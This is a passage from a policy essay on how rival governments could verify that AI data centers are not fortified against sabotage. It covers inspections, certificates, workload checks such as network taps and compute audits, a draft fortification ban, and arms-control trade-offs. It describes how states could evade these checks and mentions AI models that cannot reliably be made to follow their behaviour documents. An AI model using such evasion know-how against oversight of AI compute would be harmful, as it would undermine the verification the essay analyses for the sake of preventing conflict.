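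The cases also lean toward false alarms. Alarming explanations have sometimes been right, as with the underground factory where Nazi Germany built V-2 rockets, and agencies have missed real programs. Froscher recalls that the size of Iraq's nuclear program stunned international inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. All four cases come from American agencies, and Chinese analysts might make different mistakes or have less freedom to disagree with their leaders.

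Data centers should be easier to judge in some ways, because they are so common that an analyst can learn what a normal one looks like. In 1964, nobody in Washington had seen a site like Tallinn. Many data centers also have public permits, named suppliers and paying customers, which Kumchang-ri did not. But such records are better in the United States than in China, and Al-Shifa also had customers.

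## Ways to make the difference visible

Two days of inspections at Kumchang-ri answered questions that months of satellite images could not. A data center's owner, or the owner's government, could help rivals in a similar way by publishing designs, announcing construction, answering questions, admitting inspectors or letting outsiders check what the chips compute. Any such step is good evidence only if it would be harder for the owner of a strategically hardened site than for other owners.

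The measures can be compared using the invented country, where five of the 1,000 large data centers are hardened. A site there with an unusually large fuel supply has a 4.3% chance of being hardened.

### Standards and certificates

Existing commercial certificates can explain a suspicious combination of features. A Tier IV certificate, for example, would give an analyst reason to count a site's two active power paths, continuous cooling and internal walls as one sign instead of three.

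A Tier certificate does not show that the owner built only what the tier requires. Tiers set minimums, so a company could earn Tier IV and also pour a reinforced ceiling over its computer halls. To rule that out, an auditor would have to certify a maximum, for example that no roof is thicker than the published design requires. Commercial customers have no reason to pay for such a certificate, so governments would probably have to ask for it, and they might distrust each other's auditors.

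Publishing a general standard barely weakens security, but publishing the drawings of a particular site could weaken it a lot, because they would show an attacker what the main system and its backup have in common.

### Advance notice and direct questions

A government could tell its rivals about protective construction before it begins and give the reason, such as drone attacks nearby or an insurer's demand for a stronger roof. This would need no new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how states could move to a full agreement in stages, and notices like these could be part of an early stage.

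An owner's stated reason for a protective project is weak evidence, since a cheat can give one too. But if most owners declared their projects, the lack of a declaration would be informative. Suppose owners declare 95% of ordinary protective projects and only half of strategically hardened ones. Finding an undeclared project would then raise the estimated probability that the site with the fuel tanks is strategically hardened from 4.3% to 31%, while a declaration would lower it to 2.3%. Cheats could defeat the system by declaring everything and lying about why, so the reason has to be something a rival can check.

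Giving notice also helps a rival decide when to act, because a site is easier to sabotage before its halls are underground. Investors are an audience too. Daniel Benaim, a former US State Department official quoted by The Straits Times, expects every country in the Gulf region to look for ways to reduce the risk to its infrastructure and reassure investors. An announcement for investors would stress how much a campus can survive, which could alarm a government that relies on being able to disable it.

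A direct line would let a government ask about a site before acting on a suspicion. Nuclear powers have had crisis hotlines since the Cold War, and Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to hold ongoing talks about what each would not tolerate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that regular contact also helps a government learn whether others believe its assurances and whether they are considering preventive action. They warn, however, that private assurances are "cheap talk" because giving them requires no sacrifice.

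The owner of the campus with the large fuel supply could offer better evidence by producing records of the gas pipeline's failures, though a state that controls the pipeline company could forge them. Asking the question would also reveal what the rival had noticed, and answering it would reveal to a possible saboteur that the pipeline is unreliable.

### Inspections

Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections of data centers immediately if owners granted access. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which the other side chooses the site and gives little warning. None of the policies they list involves measuring how well a building is protected.

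Recognizing a hardened building should be easier than finding out what the chips inside it do, because an owner can delete files the night before a visit but can't remove a concrete ceiling. Suppose inspectors recognize 90% of hardened sites and wrongly suspect 5% of ordinary ones. If they visited all 104 sites with large fuel supplies, they would clear about 95 and still suspect nine, of which about four would be hardened. A cleared site would have about a 0.5% chance of being hardened, the same as a site picked at random from the full set of data centers.

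A cheat could keep some protective equipment, such as spare transformers, in a warehouse an hour away, so inspectors would need a right to visit warehouses as well as the campus. An owner who invites inspectors can also schedule the visit before any incriminating equipment arrives. Challenge inspections make that harder, but many companies would resist letting foreigners in at short notice.

Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. Without an agreement, a refusal is much weaker evidence, because companies with nothing to hide would also refuse.

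### Checking the work without exposing secrets

A government that knew a data center served only bank customers might not care how thick its roof was. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check what large numbers of AI chips are doing.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Some security features are common, but the full method has unsolved problems |
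| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Still needs development; owners could add taps to existing chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and other instruments help check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Still needs development; owners could add sensors to existing sites |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
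| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | In use, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three depend on people, and a cheat could defeat them by employing only a few loyal staff.

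Scher and Thiergart describe one approach that works like a financial audit. The owner keeps a register of everything its chips do. Verifiers rerun a sample of the jobs in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, and check that the results match. The owner then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a large training run. For example, a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifiers account for 70 million, the rest equals fewer than 3,000 chips running all month. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data center "a tall order."

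Limiting the connections between chips would be simpler. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Inspectors would still need to check that nobody had rewired the site.

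Slow network links would reassure a rival that a site is not training a large model, but not that it is not running an intelligence recursion, which *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, treats as the greatest danger. Running many copies of a finished model resembles serving customers, so a site that could not train a large model might still run thousands of automated researchers. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover how models are used as well as how they are trained.

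Better tools may take a while. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in less than two years. In February 2026, Patell and Guest cited an estimate that this family of devices might still need "several years."

### Testing a ban on fortification

A ban of the kind that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest would need exact limits. A plausible draft, covering AI data centers above 100 megawatts, might prohibit:

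- computer halls under more than 5 meters of rock, soil or concrete
- interceptors against drones or missiles
- more than one month of independent power at full load

The table applies these limits to an above-ground Tier IV cloud site, a training site with its own gas plant, and the Emirati campus as it would look if the reported redesign went ahead.

| Limit | Tier IV cloud site | Training site with a gas plant | Redesigned UAE campus |
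|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited if halls are deep enough |
| Air defense | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Independent power | Allowed, with a few days of fuel | Depends on the definition | Unclear from the reported plans |

Whether the ban covers the site with the gas plant depends on how it defines "independent." If the word means independent of the public grid, the site is banned because the plant can run for years, even though the owner only wanted power sooner. If it means able to run without any outside supply, the site is legal, because it would stop soon after somebody closed the pipeline. The second definition is better, but inspectors would have to measure the fuel stored on site.

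The Emirati campus would probably break two of the limits, even though its protection is a response to Iran's attacks. An exemption for countries under attack would fix this, but it would also give any government near a war a legal way to shelter an AI project.

An exemption for sites that accept workload checks might work better. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says the campus's first phase will be able to connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times. Inspectors could try to confirm that the site serves those customers. But they would probably not be allowed into halls that held military data, which are the halls most likely to be built inside mountains.

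The ban's size threshold would allow Norway's Lefdal mine at its present 37 megawatts but not at the 400 it plans. The UAE could avoid the ban for the remaining 4 gigawatts of its project by dividing them among 50 sites of 80 megawatts each. Counting linked sites together would prevent this, but it would also bring ordinary cloud networks under the ban.

Few companies would have to change their plans now to comply with the ban. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading AI data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. It would be harder to agree on a ban after several countries had built bunkers.

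But the ban would keep data centers exposed to missiles while their owners went on improving cybersecurity and staff checks, as they have to do anyway to stop thieves. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that a leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to fix its software flaws, until even governments struggled to hack it. If other sabotage also became infeasible, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable, according to the paper. To keep milder options like hacking and sabotage open, a ban would have to limit cybersecurity too, and hardly any company could accept that.

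### Why details that reassure a rival also help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute that rarity to a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough for one side to detect cheating, but not so much that the other side becomes easy to attack. Sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions, so the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

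Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. It is about arming, but it can be adapted to hardening. Leaving out the lower weight that the model gives to future gains, a state keeps its promise not to harden a site if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the state finishes the protection in a given period, and τ is the chance that its rival notices the unfinished work. S is the benefit the state would lose if the agreement ended, G is its gain from finished protection, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

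Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The expected gain from cheating is 5, and the agreement holds only if τ is at least 44%. If satellites give the rival a 20% chance of noticing, the state will cheat. Inspectors might raise the chance of noticing to 60%, but what they learn could also make an attack more likely to succeed. If it makes success likely enough, the rival will break the agreement and attack.

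Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows how this trade-off can cause a false alarm. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never fully reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. The owner of an ordinary data center could turn inspectors away for a similar reason.

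The trade-off is especially severe under sabotage deterrence. To show that a site is not hardened, its owner has to show that somebody could disable it, and good evidence of this comes close to instructions for doing so. MAIM requires the rival to have that knowledge, but other enemies could use it too. If the UAE showed China which computer halls had ordinary roofs, the information might reach Iran.

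Workload checks pose a similar risk to trade secrets. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns of "a fine line" between spying to follow a rival's progress and stealing the secrets needed to overtake that rival. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues recommend strict limits on what monitoring devices can collect.

A joint team inspecting buildings could work under similar limits. It might report only whether a roof was below the permitted thickness, without giving the measurement or saying where the control room was. This would protect the owner better, but a suspicious government could check less for itself and would have to rely more on the team.

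### Which kinds of agreement have worked

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied attempts to limit 24 military technologies and found that two properties made agreements difficult. One was that military and civilian uses looked alike, so inspectors had to look closely. The other was that the technology was widespread in the armed forces and the economy, so close inspection could reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Technologies with both properties almost never came under effective control.

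Satellites became more versatile during the 1970s and entered everyday military and commercial use. Three rounds of American-Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviets wanted a ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Nuclear plants can also serve both purposes, making reactor fuel or material for bombs, but they are fairly separate from the rest of the economy, so many states let international inspectors in.

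Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both properties and think agreements to limit it will fail. They suggest that states restrict how others use such technologies instead of which ones they have. For data centers, that could mean a promise to ask about a suspicious site before sabotaging it. But a covert saboteur might break the promise without anyone finding out.

The history of rockets suggests why buildings may be easier to regulate than the AI inside them. A proposed American-Soviet freeze on missiles failed in 1964, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos while space rockets still stood on open pads. This difference let American analysts tell the two programs apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the treaty talks that followed.

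Huge new underground halls could make strategic data centers recognizable in the same way, as long as commercial owners and countries at war did not build them too. An agreement that covered only such halls could rely mostly on satellites. One that covered spare generators or closed networks would need intrusive inspections of ordinary businesses and would probably fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give.

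### Reassurance about aims

A rival fears a hardened AI project because of what its owner might do with the resulting AI. Patell and Guest propose a strategy of restraint to address this fear directly. The United States would demonstrate to other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They present this as one option worth considering, not necessarily the best.

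Restraint could prevent an attack without any change to the building. If it led a rival's leaders to believe that missing a hardened project would be only 10 times worse than a mistaken attack, instead of 30 times, they would attack only when they thought the chance that a site was such a project exceeded 9.1%, rather than 3.2%. They put that chance at 4.3% for the site with the large fuel supply, so they would no longer attack it.

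Making such a promise believable is much harder. Patell and Guest explain that spending money to show good intentions would not work well, because an aggressive state would gladly spend it too. Such a state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, since it plans to dominate everyone afterward. They consider a deposit more promising, where the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But world domination might be worth more than any deposit, and a later president might have different aims.

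The United States could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI models should behave. That would send a signal, but developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably. To give a firm guarantee, the United States would also have to prove that it had no secret AI systems exempt from the rule, which might require tracking chips across the country. Strong reassurance about U.S. aims would therefore depend on some of the same checks as reassurance about data centers.

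Hendrycks and Khoja think states cannot trust a rival's promises about superintelligence at all. Patell and Guest concede that restraint would probably not fully reassure a government certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it against others. They think most governments will be less certain, so a modest increase in trust could prevent a war.

A vulnerable data center reassures a rival only while sabotage could still stop the project, but the owner's restraint can also reassure the rival afterward. Once the owner has superintelligence, destroying the data center may come too late, and the rival's safety would depend on how the owner used the superintelligence.
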